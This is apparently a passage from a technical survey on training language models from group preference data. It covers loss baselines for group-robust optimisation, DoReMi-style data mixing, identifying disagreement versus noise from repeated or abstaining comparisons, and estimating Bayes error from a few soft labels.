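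### Three candidates for the constant

Developers could subtract the same constant for every group, the best loss of a model trained on that group alone, or a minimum loss estimated from outside the training process.

| Constant | What developers measure | Extra cost | How it tends to err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all groups | Only each group's current loss | None | Makes divided or inconsistent groups look neglected |
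| Best loss of a dedicated model | That model's loss on held-out records from the group | At least one training run per group | Too high for small groups, which hides neglect |
| External floor | How much people's answers to the same comparison vary | New annotation | Lower than the model class can reach, which overstates what training can fix |

Subtracting the same constant from each group's loss is reasonable when the groups' tasks are about equally hard. Słowik and Bottou illustrate this with a linear classifier and two populations that need different decision boundaries. Minimising the average loss gave 97% accuracy on the majority and 58% on the minority, while worst-case training gave 83% and 82%. In their counterexample, one group's data came from bad cameras. That group dominates worst-case training, just as a group with internal disagreement does when the data are preferences.

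A dedicated model gives a baseline that reflects the group's disagreement and noise. Because this baseline is the minimum loss over one model class, it also includes any error that the whole class shares. Subtracting it shows how much the group loses by sharing a model with the others. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, call the approach "simple but costly". For a language model, it requires a fine-tuning run for each group, and usually several, because the best settings will differ between groups.

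An external floor comes from people's answers, for example from asking many members of a group about the same pair of responses. It approximates the minimum loss over all possible models, so a poor training run cannot distort it, but the model class may be unable to reach it. Subtracting this floor would leave the three people whose preferences form a cycle with an excess of 0.057 however long a score-based model trained, and a group-robust method would keep adding weight to them. The excess is real, but removing it requires a different kind of model.

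Słowik and Bottou also mention a proposal by Meinshausen and Bühlmann to use the variance of the outcome as the constant. For squared loss, this is the error from always predicting the group's average, so the objective rewards how much of the variation the model explains. This constant is of little use for pairwise choices, because if developers randomise which response comes first, every group picks the first response about half the time. The variance is then 0.25 for every group, and the constants are equal again.

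### Baselines for small groups

A dedicated model for a small group learns from few records, so its loss is usually well above the lowest the group could have. Suppose A is small and its dedicated model predicts 75% where the true share is 90%. The baseline is then 0.398 instead of 0.325. The main model predicts 70% for A, with a loss of 0.441, so its excess loss appears to be 0.043 when it is really 0.116. The inflated baseline hides nearly two thirds of the neglect, and would hide all of it if the dedicated model did no better than 70%. This error is especially harmful because the groups most likely to be neglected are often those with the fewest records.

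The choice of baseline also affects training. When the two groups must share a prediction, minimax regret sets it at 73.8% with the correct baselines, but at 69.6% with A's inflated baseline. The lower prediction is worse for A, and it results from developers having too little data to show how much A's loss could be reduced.

Słowik and Bottou suggest borrowing data from the other groups. Developers train on the small group's records with a weight of one and everyone else's with a smaller weight, chosen to give the best validation performance on the small group. For a language model, a similar approach would be to train on everyone's data and then fine-tune on the group's. They also point out that no model can beat a group's best achievable loss. If the shared model has a lower loss on the group than the dedicated model, the baseline was wrong and the shared model's loss should replace it.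 This check takes no extra work, but it catches only errors large enough to make the excess loss negative.

With 200 held-out records from A, the loss of a perfect model has a standard error of about 0.047, which is large compared with an excess of 0.116. Developers can measure the excess more precisely by scoring both models on the same records and averaging the differences in loss. The difference between the 70% and 90% predictions then has a standard error of about 0.029, so the excess is four standard errors from zero. Testing the models on separate sets of 200 records would give a standard error of 0.050.

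Using training loss as the baseline causes the opposite error. If A's dedicated model memorised its records and reached a training loss of 0.1, A's excess would appear to be 0.341, three times the true value. The shared prediction would rise to 84%, and B's loss to 0.93. A would no longer be neglected, but B would be worse off because A's baseline is a loss that no model could reach on new data.

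### Group-size adjustments

Overfitting can also lower a small group's loss in the main model, which makes the group look better served than it is. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found this in an image task called Waterbirds. The model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images edited to show most waterbirds against water and most landbirds against land. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, had only 56 of the 4,795 training images. With standard settings, worst-case training reached 100% training accuracy in every group, but only 76.9% test accuracy in the worst group. Once the training losses are all close to zero, they no longer differ enough to guide the group weights.

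Stronger regularisation, which stops the model from fitting its training data perfectly, raised the worst group's test accuracy to 84.6%. The smallest group still had a gap of 15.4 percentage points between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an estimate of each group's gap to its training loss:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{g}\left[\hat L_g(w) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right],$$

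where $\hat L_g$ is the training loss, $n_g$ the number of training examples from the group, and $C$ a constant that developers tune. In the notation of calibrated DRO, the calibration constant is $-C/\sqrt{n_g}$. Smaller groups get a larger addition because models overfit them more easily.

The adjustment raised accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On a dataset of celebrity faces, where the gaps between training and test accuracy varied less, accuracy in the worst group rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. The best value of $C$ for Waterbirds was 2. When $C$ was 4, the method overcompensated, improving small groups at the expense of large ones.

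This adjustment corrects for sampling error. It depends on the group's size and not on its members' answers, so it doesn't account for disagreement or noise. If A and B have the same number of records, both scores rise by the same amount and B's is still higher. Four times as many records would halve the adjustment but leave B's floor at 0.688. If a group is both small and divided, the adjustment raises a score that is already too high, whereas subtracting a floor would lower it.

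If training losses set the weights, a developer could use both corrections, adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ and subtracting the estimated floor. If held-out losses set the weights, the size adjustment is unnecessary, because those losses already include the effects of overfitting. Tuning $C$ on preference data needs some care. Sagawa and colleagues judged it by the worst group's validation accuracy, which would mostly reflect a deeply divided group if there is one.

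### Asking whether the baselines are acceptable

Słowik and Bottou turn their theory into five recommendations:

1. Identify the groups at risk in the available data.
2. For each group in isolation, find the best performance the chosen type of model can reach.
3. Decide whether those performances are acceptable. If they are not, find out why before using any robust method.
4. Train one model with calibrated DRO, using the best performances as constants, so that no group does much worse than it would with a dedicated model.
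5. Deploy the model on an experimental basis, collect more data and examine the worst-predicted cases for a group that the developers missed. If there is one, add it and start again.

The third step matters most for a group with a high preference loss. Robust training only redistributes performance among groups, and it cannot lower any group's loss below the best that a model built for that group alone could achieve. Suppose B's dedicated model also has a loss of 0.688. Calibrated DRO will then compute an excess of zero and give B no extra weight. That is correct for training, but it doesn't mean B is well served. A model that can barely predict what B's members want may be unacceptable to them, and developers who go straight to the fourth step would never consider that possibility.

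If the baseline is unacceptable, Słowik and Bottou recommend looking for the cause, such as too little data, poor data or an unsuitable model. With preference data, the cause may also be persistent disagreement or within-person noise, and the baseline cannot separate the two.

In the algorithm Słowik and Bottou describe, a group's weight grows while its calibrated loss is the highest. The weight can keep rising while the model hardly changes, until the algorithm is effectively training on that group alone. They take this as a sign that the model has reached its limit on the group and that robust training cannot help. Developers could spot this by logging the weights, though the limit might come from the people's answers or from the model.

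The fourth step requires a large enough model. A model that serves every group often has to be larger than the best model for any single group. If it is too small, some excess loss will remain even with perfect baselines.

The fifth step is harder with preferences than with the tasks Słowik and Bottou had in mind. In a speech recogniser, a cluster of errors may reveal an accent that the developers overlooked. With pairwise choices, many of the worst-predicted records will be ones where a person went against the majority on a contested pair. Developers would need several choices from the same people to tell a missed group from ordinary variation.

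### DoReMi and what later work found

An early large-scale use of excess loss came from pretraining, where the groups are sources of text and not people. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, wanted to decide how much web text, code, scientific writing and so on to include in a language model's training data. The method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on an initial mixture of the sources.
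2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO. A source gains weight when the proxy's loss on it exceeds the reference model's loss. Average the weights over the whole run.
3. Train the large model in the ordinary way on data drawn according to those average weights.

The reference loss roughly measures difficulty. Nearly random text has a high loss under both models, so its excess loss is small and it gets little weight. Xie and colleagues tested this by using each model's loss alone, and neither version matched the full method. The proxy's raw loss favours the hardest sources, while the reference model's loss favours the easiest.

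They used two models with 280 million parameters to choose the mixture for a model with 8 billion, training on The Pile, a collection of 22 sources. Average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points over the default mixture, and the large model matched the default's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation needed to train the large one. The loss also fell on all 22 sources, including those that received less weight.

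DoReMi's treatment of negative excess losses would cause trouble with preference data. Its group DRO optimiser requires non-negative losses, so DoReMi sets the excess on each token (a word or part of a word) to zero wherever the proxy beats the reference. The averages then include the cases where the proxy does worse than the reference but don't offset them with the cases where it does better. Suppose a model predicts 60% for B and the reference predicts the correct 55%. The true excess is 0.005 nats, but setting negative values to zero record by record gives 0.053, about ten times as much. For A, where the model predicts 70% and the reference predicts the correct 90%, the excess rises from 0.116 to 0.226, only about double. The procedure inflates the divided group's score by a much larger factor, which brings back part of the problem that the baseline was meant to remove. Averaging over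 each group before replacing negative values avoids this.

The reference model is also a weaker baseline than a dedicated one, because it is trained on a mixture. If the mixture gives a source too little weight, the reference loss on that source is high and the proxy's excess loss looks small. Xie and colleagues found that the choice of reference affected the weights. On a second dataset, one round of the method gave about the same accuracy as equal shares. Training a new reference model on the resulting weights and repeating the procedure matched the accuracy of weights tuned directly on the test tasks. The weights also changed with the size of the small models. Models with 280 million parameters gave one collection of web pages 61% of the weight, while models with a billion parameters gave the most weight to a different collection.

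Later studies had less success with the method. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of choosing mixtures on six combinations of text sources, using models with 160 million parameters. DoReMi beat equal shares on three of the six. On one of the others, its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) was 6.9 points higher than the 41.6 obtained with equal shares. No earlier method tested was reliably better than equal shares. The paper attributes the failures to inaccurate assumptions about how training on one source changes the loss on the others. DoReMi's update ignores these effects and uses only each source's own excess loss. *Chameleon* (2025) cites earlier reports that DoReMi's weights are unstable or difficult to reproduce, and estimates that finding them takes over 10% of the compute needed to train its own base model.

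In a result directly relevant to small groups, *TANDEM* (2026) reports that DoReMi did much worse than sampling the sources equally when some of them had little text, and that the problem grew with model size. The reference model had been trained on equal shares, so it saw the small sources many times and overfitted them, which made its losses an unreliable baseline. A new reference model trained on the sources' natural proportions avoided severe overfitting and recovered most of the lost performance.

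| Perplexity with limited data | 160M parameters | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 31.5 | 29.6 | 29.9 |
| DoReMi, reference trained on equal shares | 36.9 | 54.6 | 56.5 |
| Natural proportions | 31.0 | 27.8 | 27.3 |
| DoReMi, reference trained on natural proportions | 30.8 | 27.3 | 26.1 |
| TANDEM | 28.1 | 25.0 | 24.4 |

The DoReMi rows differ only in how the reference model was trained, so the baseline alone accounts for a difference of about 30 points in the largest model. With the better reference, DoReMi improved only slightly on natural proportions. These experiments show that a bad baseline can be worse than no baseline, but not whether excess loss protects the worst-off group of people, because they scored average perplexity across sources of text.

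TANDEM replaces the fixed reference with one that updates as the model trains. Periodically, it copies the current model and trains both for a few steps, giving the copy some additional data. It then gives more weight to the sources on which the copy improves most. For preference groups, this would measure whether more data still helps, without requiring an estimate of the group's lowest achievable loss. Group A would gain weight, but disagreement among group B's members would not raise B's weight.

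## What comparison data can and cannot reveal about disagreement

A baseline cannot separate persistent disagreement from within-person noise, and forced choices can also hide indifference between the responses. Saravanan and colleagues work out which kinds of data can separate these three cases. They analyze each question (a prompt with two responses) separately and assume nothing about how people score responses.

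### Three quantities behind one share

On any occasion, a member of the group may prefer the first response, prefer the second, or have no strict preference. The last case covers ties, refusals and pairs that the person cannot compare. Let $u_i$ be the probability that member $i$ has no strict preference, and let the member's lean $m_i$ be the probability of preferring the first response minus the probability of preferring the second. A lean of 1 means that the member always prefers the first response, and a lean of −1 that the member always prefers the second. Three quantities then describe the group:

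- the average preference $m$, which is the mean of the leans;
- persistent disagreement $\tau$, which is the variance of the leans;
- the no-preference share $u$, which is the mean of the $u_i$.

Most annotation interfaces require people to choose one of the two responses. In the model, people with no strict preference then toss a fair coin. On average, half of them choose each response, so the share of the whole group choosing the first response is $\eta = (1+m)/2$. For group B, where 55% choose the first response, $m$ is 0.1.

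### Three worlds with the same split

Suppose the choices are anonymous, so that developers cannot link two answers to the same person. Theorem 3.1 gives the exact limits of what such data show. For a given average preference $m$, the other two quantities can take any values that satisfy

$$0 \le u \le 1-|m|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1-u-m^2,$$

and every permitted combination produces identical data. When a question splits the group 50/50, $m$ is zero and the limits allow three extreme worlds.

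| World | $\tau$ | $u$ | Two different people disagree | One person's two answers disagree | Would decline to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two fixed camps | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

In the first world, each person names a favourite whenever asked but is equally likely to name either response. In the second, half the group always prefers the first response and the other half always prefers the second. In the third, the disagreement appears only because the interface forces people to choose.

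The upper limit on $\tau$ holds because a person who often has no preference cannot also lean strongly toward one response. A group reaches the limit when each member always prefers the first response, always prefers the second, or never has a preference. A group of identical members has a $\tau$ of zero, and mixing the two kinds of group gives every value in between.

The ambiguity is greatest for groups with the highest loss floors. In group A, where 90% choose the first response, $\tau$ can be at most 0.36 and $u$ at most 0.2. In group B, the limits are 0.99 and 0.9.

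Saravanan and colleagues also prove that no statistical test can get around this. They compare two worlds with the same average preferences, one that calls for more careful annotation and one that calls for personalised answers. Both worlds generate the same anonymous choices, so any test that uses only those choices will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Adding annotators or questions does not help. Developers could still guess correctly from other evidence, such as interviews.

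The floor and the excess depend only on $\eta$ and the model's prediction, and Pukdee and colleagues show that anonymous choices identify $\eta$. With enough answers to each question, developers can therefore detect neglect without knowing who gave which answer, but they cannot tell what produces the floor.

### Asking twice and allowing people to decline

Asking the same person twice identifies persistent disagreement. Code a choice of the first response as $+1$ and of the second as $-1$. For any two answers $Y$ and $Y'$, the product $YY'$ is 1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, so

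$$P(Y \ne Y') = \frac{1-\mathbb{E}[YY']}{2}.$$

Two people drawn at random answer independently, so the expected product is $m^2$. Two answers from member $i$ have an expected product of $m_i^2$, provided that they are independent draws from that member's stable tendencies. Averaged over members, this is $m^2+\tau$. The two disagreement rates are therefore

$$D_{\text{different}} = \frac{1-m^2}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{same}} = \frac{1-m^2-\tau}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

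Persistent disagreement is twice the gap between the rates. It also equals the covariance between one person's two answers, coded as above.

Repeating a comparison cannot distinguish a group where everyone is unsure from one where nobody has a preference, because people contradict themselves half the time in both. Letting people decline to answer does distinguish the two, because the share who decline is $u$. But that option alone cannot distinguish unsure people from fixed camps, so developers need both kinds of data to identify all three quantities.

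### How many answers this takes

Saravanan and colleagues turn the three quantities into a decision rule. If the no-preference share exceeds a cut-off, developers should collect richer feedback or have the system abstain. Otherwise, they should personalise if persistent disagreement exceeds its own cut-off, and treat the variation as noise if it does not. Developers check the no-preference share first to avoid personalising answers to questions on which many people have no view.

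The amount of data required depends on $\Gamma$, the smallest distance between any true value and its cut-off. To classify all of $Q$ questions correctly with probability $1-\delta$, the following numbers per question are sufficient:

$$n_{\text{anonymous}} \ge \frac{128}{\Gamma^2}\log\frac{6Q}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{repeat pairs}} \ge \frac{32}{\Gamma^2}\log\frac{6Q}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{with abstention}} \ge \frac{2}{\Gamma^2}\log\frac{6Q}{\delta}.$$

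The last number is the smallest because developers can count abstentions directly, whereas $\tau$ is a difference between two estimates.

The test of the rule used 360 simulated questions, with both cut-offs at 0.15. A third of the questions had high persistent disagreement (0.35), a third had a high no-preference share (0.35), and a third had low levels of both (0.02 each). The average preferences were the same in all three sets. Each question received 512 anonymous choices, between 2 and 64 repeat pairs, and the same number of answers with an abstain option.

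Without repeated questions or an abstain option, the rule always chose "noise" and was right a third of the time. Adding only repeats let it identify the persistent disagreement, but it still mistook the no-preference questions for noise. Adding only the abstain option let it identify the no-preference questions but not the persistent disagreement. In both cases it classified at most about two thirds of the questions correctly. It recovered all three sets only when it had both kinds of data. The simulated annotators followed the model's assumptions exactly, so the test checks the mathematics but not whether real annotators behave this way.

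For these settings and 95% confidence, the formulas require about 81,000 anonymous choices, 20,000 repeat pairs and 1,300 answers with abstention for every question. These are conservative guarantees, and the simulation worked with far less data. But even with 64 repeat pairs, random error would put about one in seven noise questions over the cut-off for persistent disagreement.

Small samples also bias the simplest estimate of $\tau$. It squares an estimate of the average preference $m$, so it is too low by $(1-m^2)/n$ on average, where $n$ is the number of anonymous choices. With five choices on an evenly split question, this bias is 0.2. Saravanan and colleagues give a corrected estimate that removes it.

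### Applying the result inside one group

Developers investigating a group's high loss usually need only an average across questions, not a result for each one. The gap identity also holds for averages, so they can pool a thousand questions, each with one repeat pair and one pair of answers from two members. If the pairs are independent, the estimate of average $\tau$ has a standard error of at most about 0.045. Both members must come from that group, because pairs from different groups would add disagreement between groups to the estimate.

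Repeats can distinguish three possible memberships of group B that all have the same floor of 0.688 nats.

| How B's members choose | Different members disagree | One member's answers disagree | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pick the first response 55% of the time | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0 |
| Half pick it 90% of the time, half 20% | 49.5% | 25% | 0.49 |
| 55% always pick it, 45% never do | 49.5% | 0% | 0.99 |

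For squared losses, the repeat rate determines exactly how much of the floor comes from within-person noise. The IPO floor is $D_{\text{different}}/(2\beta^2)$, and noise accounts for $D_{\text{same}}/(2\beta^2)$ of it. In the second row of the table, where $\beta$ is 0.01, noise accounts for 1,250 of B's floor of 2,475.

For log loss, the split is only approximate, because entropy depends on more than the variance of the leans. Suppose about half the members always give the same answer, with 55% of them favouring the first response, and each of the other members picks it 55% of the time. The share and $\tau$ are the same as in the second row, but persistent disagreement accounts for 0.341 nats of the floor instead of 0.275.

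A high $\tau$ also doesn't guarantee that personalisation will work. It means that people would give the same answer if asked the same question again. To personalise, developers must predict a person's answer to a new question from their answers to old ones, which requires the group's divisions to follow some pattern across questions. If B divides differently on each question, its members' old answers may not help predict their new ones, even if each member is perfectly consistent.

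### Where the assumptions may fail

The gap identity assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first. People who remember their first answer may simply repeat it, which makes random choices look like firm preferences. Suppose each member of B chooses the first response 55% of the time, but 40% of repeat answers are copied from memory. The repeat disagreement rate falls from 49.5% to 29.7%, and $\tau$ appears to be 0.40 when it is zero. Only measuring repeat rates at different intervals can show how serious this problem is.

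Longer intervals between repeated comparisons weaken the assumption that people's tendencies are stable. Someone who changes their mind between sessions will look noisy, even if they held a firm view each time. The interval also affects what counts as persistent. A bad mood that lasts all afternoon counts as a stable trait if someone repeats the comparison ten minutes later, but as noise if they repeat it the next week.

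It is also an idealisation to assume that people with no preference choose as if by tossing a fair coin. They may favour the longer response or the one on the left. If their habit has bias $c$, from −1 to 1, the average of the recorded choices becomes $m + cu$ instead of $m$. Suppose half the group has no preference and always picks the longer response, while the other half has real preferences and is evenly divided. Then 75% of the group's choices favour the longer response.

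Such habits can also make repeated comparisons misleading. If half the group has no preference and always picks the longer response, and the other half prefers the shorter, nobody contradicts themselves when asked again. The gap identity then gives a $\tau$ of 1, as if there were two fixed camps, but the variance of the true leans is only 0.25. Randomising the order of the responses would turn a habit of picking the left one into noise, but it would not affect a habit of picking the longer one.

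Developers can check the coin assumption by giving the same questions to two comparable groups, only one of which can abstain. If undecided people who must choose are equally likely to pick either response, the first response's lead over the second, as a share of everyone asked, should be the same in both groups. A difference suggests that undecided people tend to favour one response, or that the option to abstain changed behaviour, perhaps because declining takes less effort than reading two long responses.

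Even accurate values of all three quantities leave some causes unresolved:

- **Persistent disagreement** may reflect different values, but also a stable misreading of the instructions. Saravanan and colleagues make no claim about which it is.
- **Within-person noise** may come from careless answers or from a real but weak preference. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that, in a standard choice model, two-way choices identify only the difference in reward divided by the amount of noise. Doubling both changes nothing in the data.
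- **Having no preference** may mean that two responses are equally good or that the person is torn between them. Separate buttons for these answers would distinguish them. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) examined 20 interviews in which people made forced choices about who should receive a kidney, and looked for signs of indecision in what they said. Those signs do not appear in a record of the choices alone.

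### Choosing among three responses

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, ask whether developers can recover the whole distribution of preferences in a population. They assume that a person's score for a response is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and that the weights $\theta$ vary between people. If $d$ is the difference in features between two responses, the share of people who prefer the first is the average of $\sigma(\theta\cdot d)$ over the population.

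When each person makes only one two-way choice, this average can hide any amount of conflict. If half the people have weights $\theta$ and half have the opposite weights, their choices split 50/50 on every pair, whatever $\theta$ is, so even infinitely many annotators would not reveal the conflict. Assuming that the same weights govern every question therefore doesn't resolve the ambiguity in Theorem 3.1.

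Asking people to pick the best of three responses helps distinguish disagreement from indifference. Suppose the only feature is length, with values of 1, 0 and −1 for a long, a medium and a short response. In one population, everyone gives length a weight of zero. In another, half give it a weight of 2 and half a weight of −2. Both populations split evenly on every pair. But when choosing among all three, the first picks the medium response 33% of the time and the second only 12%, because people with strong views on length rarely choose it.

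Fox and colleagues proved a more general result in 2012: choices among three or more responses identify the distribution of weights if extreme weights are rare enough, the features vary sufficiently, and the responses shown to people don't depend on their preferences. Identification means only that unlimited data would reveal the distribution. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) shows that identification of the distribution's quantiles is "irregular", so in practice estimates improve more slowly than the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate.

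Three-way choices do not replace asking the same person the same question again. Suppose each person wants long responses on some days and short ones on others, with weights of 2 and −2. The medium response again gets 12%, although no one differs persistently from anyone else. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that each person's weights stay fixed, and repeating questions would test that assumption.

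They also do not measure the no-preference share. The word "ternary" causes some confusion here because *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses "ternary preferences" for data that allow ties. Allowing ties is closer to offering an abstain option than to offering a choice among three responses.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with simulated users who each made one choice between phrases describing personality traits. Thirty percent of the users had one personality, 30% had its exact opposite, and 40% had a third. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, alternates between estimating each user's type and training a separate model for each type.

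| Accuracy in predicting choices | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, one model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped the two opposed types, but they still did far worse than was possible with known types. Some of the gain may be simply because a three-way choice carries more information than a two-way one.

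Collecting many two-way choices from each person is an alternative, though the number required grows with the number of features. In a second experiment, simulated users from four countries each answered 32 opinion questions. EM-DPO and ordinary DPO both came within 2.5 percentage points of the models trained on the true countries, so the experiment is a weak test of whether EM-DPO found the countries.

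### One model for people of unknown type

Developers often need a single model because they don't know a user's type when the user asks a question. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) aim to maximize average reward across user types. They prove that anonymous choices are not enough to determine even which of two responses has the higher average reward.

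In Group B, members pick the first response 55% of the time overall, but either response could have the higher average reward. If every member picks the first response 55% of the time, its average reward under the Bradley–Terry model is 0.20 higher than the second's. If 80% of members pick it 68% of the time and the other 20% pick it only 3% of the time, the overall share is still 55%, but the minority's preference is strong enough to make the second response's average reward 0.09 higher.

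DPO on anonymous data ranks responses by how often they beat a randomly drawn alternative, which can favour a compromise that few people want. In one example, one type of user strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but DPO favours medium. The ranking also depends on which alternatives are in the dataset. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 survey questions and found that changing the mix of alternatives could alter the ranking on 306 of them. *The Sign Estimator* describes a related distortion, in which standard training gives weak preferences too much influence relative to strong ones.

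If developers have a label from every type on every question, they can learn the best single model by training only on the questions where all types agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any DPO-style loss guaranteed to find that model must discard the questions where types disagree. In an experiment with three simulated types who preferred different lengths, this approach raised a language model's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, the researchers redrew the simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real annotators. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the rewards would use all the data but require more models.

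A less demanding partial remedy needs only pairs of answers from the same person. Shirali and colleagues use these pairs to estimate how much the difference in reward varies between people, then correct the DPO loss for it. The calculation uses the same covariance as the repeat method. This covariance equals the variance of members' probabilities of choosing the first response, which is $\tau/4$. In a small simulation, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise between three types, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward.

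The two answers from each person can be to different questions. A model learns to predict how one person will answer any two questions, and developers then apply it to the same question twice. This avoids people remembering their earlier answers, and it can use existing datasets that record who made each choice. But the estimate of persistent disagreement depends on how well the model generalises to pairs of identical questions, which it may never have seen.

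## Estimating the lowest achievable loss from repeated labels

Developers can measure how far a group's loss lies above its floor, the lowest loss any possible model could achieve, without knowing why the members disagree. They need several members to compare the same two responses, which gives an estimate of the soft label $\eta$ for each pair. However, few projects can afford more than three to five labels per pair, and simple estimates from so few labels underestimate the floor.

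### The Bayes error from soft labels

When the loss counts wrong predictions, the best classifier names the majority response on every pair and is wrong whenever a member picks the other one. The Bayes error is therefore the average size of the minority:

$$\text{Bayes error} = \mathbb{E}\big[\min(\eta,\,1-\eta)\big].$$

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate the lowest achievable error rate by averaging $\min(\eta_i, 1-\eta_i)$ over a sample of items with soft labels $\eta_i$. Developers can do this without a trained model or the prompts and responses. If the soft labels are exact, the estimate is right on average, and with 1,000 pairs it has a 95% probability of being within about 2 percentage points of the true value.

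Developers have only $k$ labels per pair, so they estimate the Bayes error with the observed minority share. Suppose the true split is 50/50 and three annotators label each pair. They are unanimous a quarter of the time, which gives a minority share of zero. Otherwise they split 2–1, which gives a third. The average estimate is 0.25, although the Bayes error is 0.5. A fourth annotator raises the average to 0.3125, and a fifth leaves it unchanged. The estimate is too low because any chance imbalance reduces the observed minority share, which cannot exceed one half.

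The table gives the average plug-in estimate for an evenly split group and for the two groups of the running example, where 90% of A and 55% of B prefer the first response.

| True split | 3 labels | 4 labels | 10 labels | 50 labels | Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.377 | 0.444 | 0.5 |
| B, 55/45 | 0.248 | 0.309 | 0.371 | 0.430 | 0.45 |
| A, 90/10 | 0.090 | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.1 |

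The bias is small for A and large for B. With three labels per pair, a model that always names the majority response would appear to have an excess error of 1 percentage point on A and 20 on B, although its true excess is zero on both. Subtracting this floor would make B look neglected, which is the mistake the floor was supposed to prevent.

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, prove that the estimate never errs high on average and bound how far it can err low:

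$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left\{\frac{\eta(1-\eta)}{k\,|2\eta-1|},\ \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2k}}\right\}\right] \;\le\; \text{bias} \;\le\; 0.$$

For pairs with a clear majority, the first term applies and the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/k$. For pairs near an even split, the bias is only guaranteed to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. This is consistent with their simulations, where the bias fell roughly as $k^{-0.91}$ when two classes partly overlapped and as $k^{-0.50}$ when they completely overlapped.

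A version of the bound needs only an upper limit on the Bayes error, such as the error of a good existing model. For a two-class version of the image dataset CIFAR-10, a vision model's error of 0.05% and about 50 labels per image limit the bias to 0.00276, compared with 0.557 under the earlier bound by Ishida and colleagues. Preference data would benefit much less. If the best known model is wrong 35% of the time, the same formula with 50 labels gives a limit of about 0.18.

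The bias disappears if developers know which response the majority prefers on each pair. They can then estimate the Bayes error by counting how often annotators chose the other response, and Ishida and colleagues show that this estimate is unbiased even with one label per pair. But the majority is hardest to identify on the contested pairs that cause the bias. If developers used a model's guesses instead, they would be measuring the model's error rate, which is higher than the Bayes error if any guess is wrong.

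Statistical corrections help, but they depend on assumptions about how $\eta$ varies between items. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) compared several estimators on emotion-labelled texts with about 3.4 annotators each. With seven categories, the estimated lowest error ranged from 0.258 for the plug-in method to 0.391 for a method designed for small samples. The estimated unavoidable share of one classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the estimator. Inoshita concludes only that at least about a third of the error was unavoidable.

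### When the soft labels are distorted

Developers might avoid the cost of repeated labels by asking each annotator, or a language model, how confident they are, but their answers can be badly distorted. Even label shares from many annotators can mislead if those people saw something different from the people who labelled the test set. Around 50 annotators labelled each CIFAR-10 image after it had been shrunk, which made the images harder to recognise. Ishida and colleagues used these labels to estimate the lowest possible error, and found that a vision model's error on the original labels was below that estimate. When they scored the model on labels drawn from the same annotators, its error was level with the estimate or slightly above it. For preference data, an estimate of the lowest achievable loss is therefore comparable with a model's loss only if both come from the same group under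 the same conditions.

Ushio and colleagues propose a correction that uses distorted soft labels together with one ordinary label per item:

1. Sort the items by their distorted soft labels.
2. Find the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that fits the ordinary labels best in squared error. This is isotonic regression.
3. Average the smaller of each fitted probability and its complement.

The method only requires the distorted labels to rank the items correctly. Its error then shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of items, so halving the error takes about eight times as many items. If the soft labels contain random noise, the error bound increases by a multiple of the noise's standard deviation, which is at most $1/(2\sqrt{k})$ when each soft label is an average of $k$ labels. In simulations with 3 to 100 labels per item, the correction worked well even with few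 labels. The uncorrected estimate sometimes got worse with more labels, because the average converged to the distorted share.

The Bayes error of real data is unknown, so Ushio and colleagues added known amounts of random label noise and penalised estimates that fell outside the range this noise implied. Isotonic regression had penalties between 0.0001 and 0.0031 on six datasets. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, did about as well. Beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve, had penalties of up to 0.088.

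Calibration alone does not make the estimate accurate. Suppose a group picks the first response 90% of the time on half its pairs and 10% of the time on the rest. Predicting 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated, since half of all choices favour the first response. But it gives an estimated Bayes error of 0.5 when the true value is 0.1. Overestimating the floor this much would make neglect look like internal disagreement.

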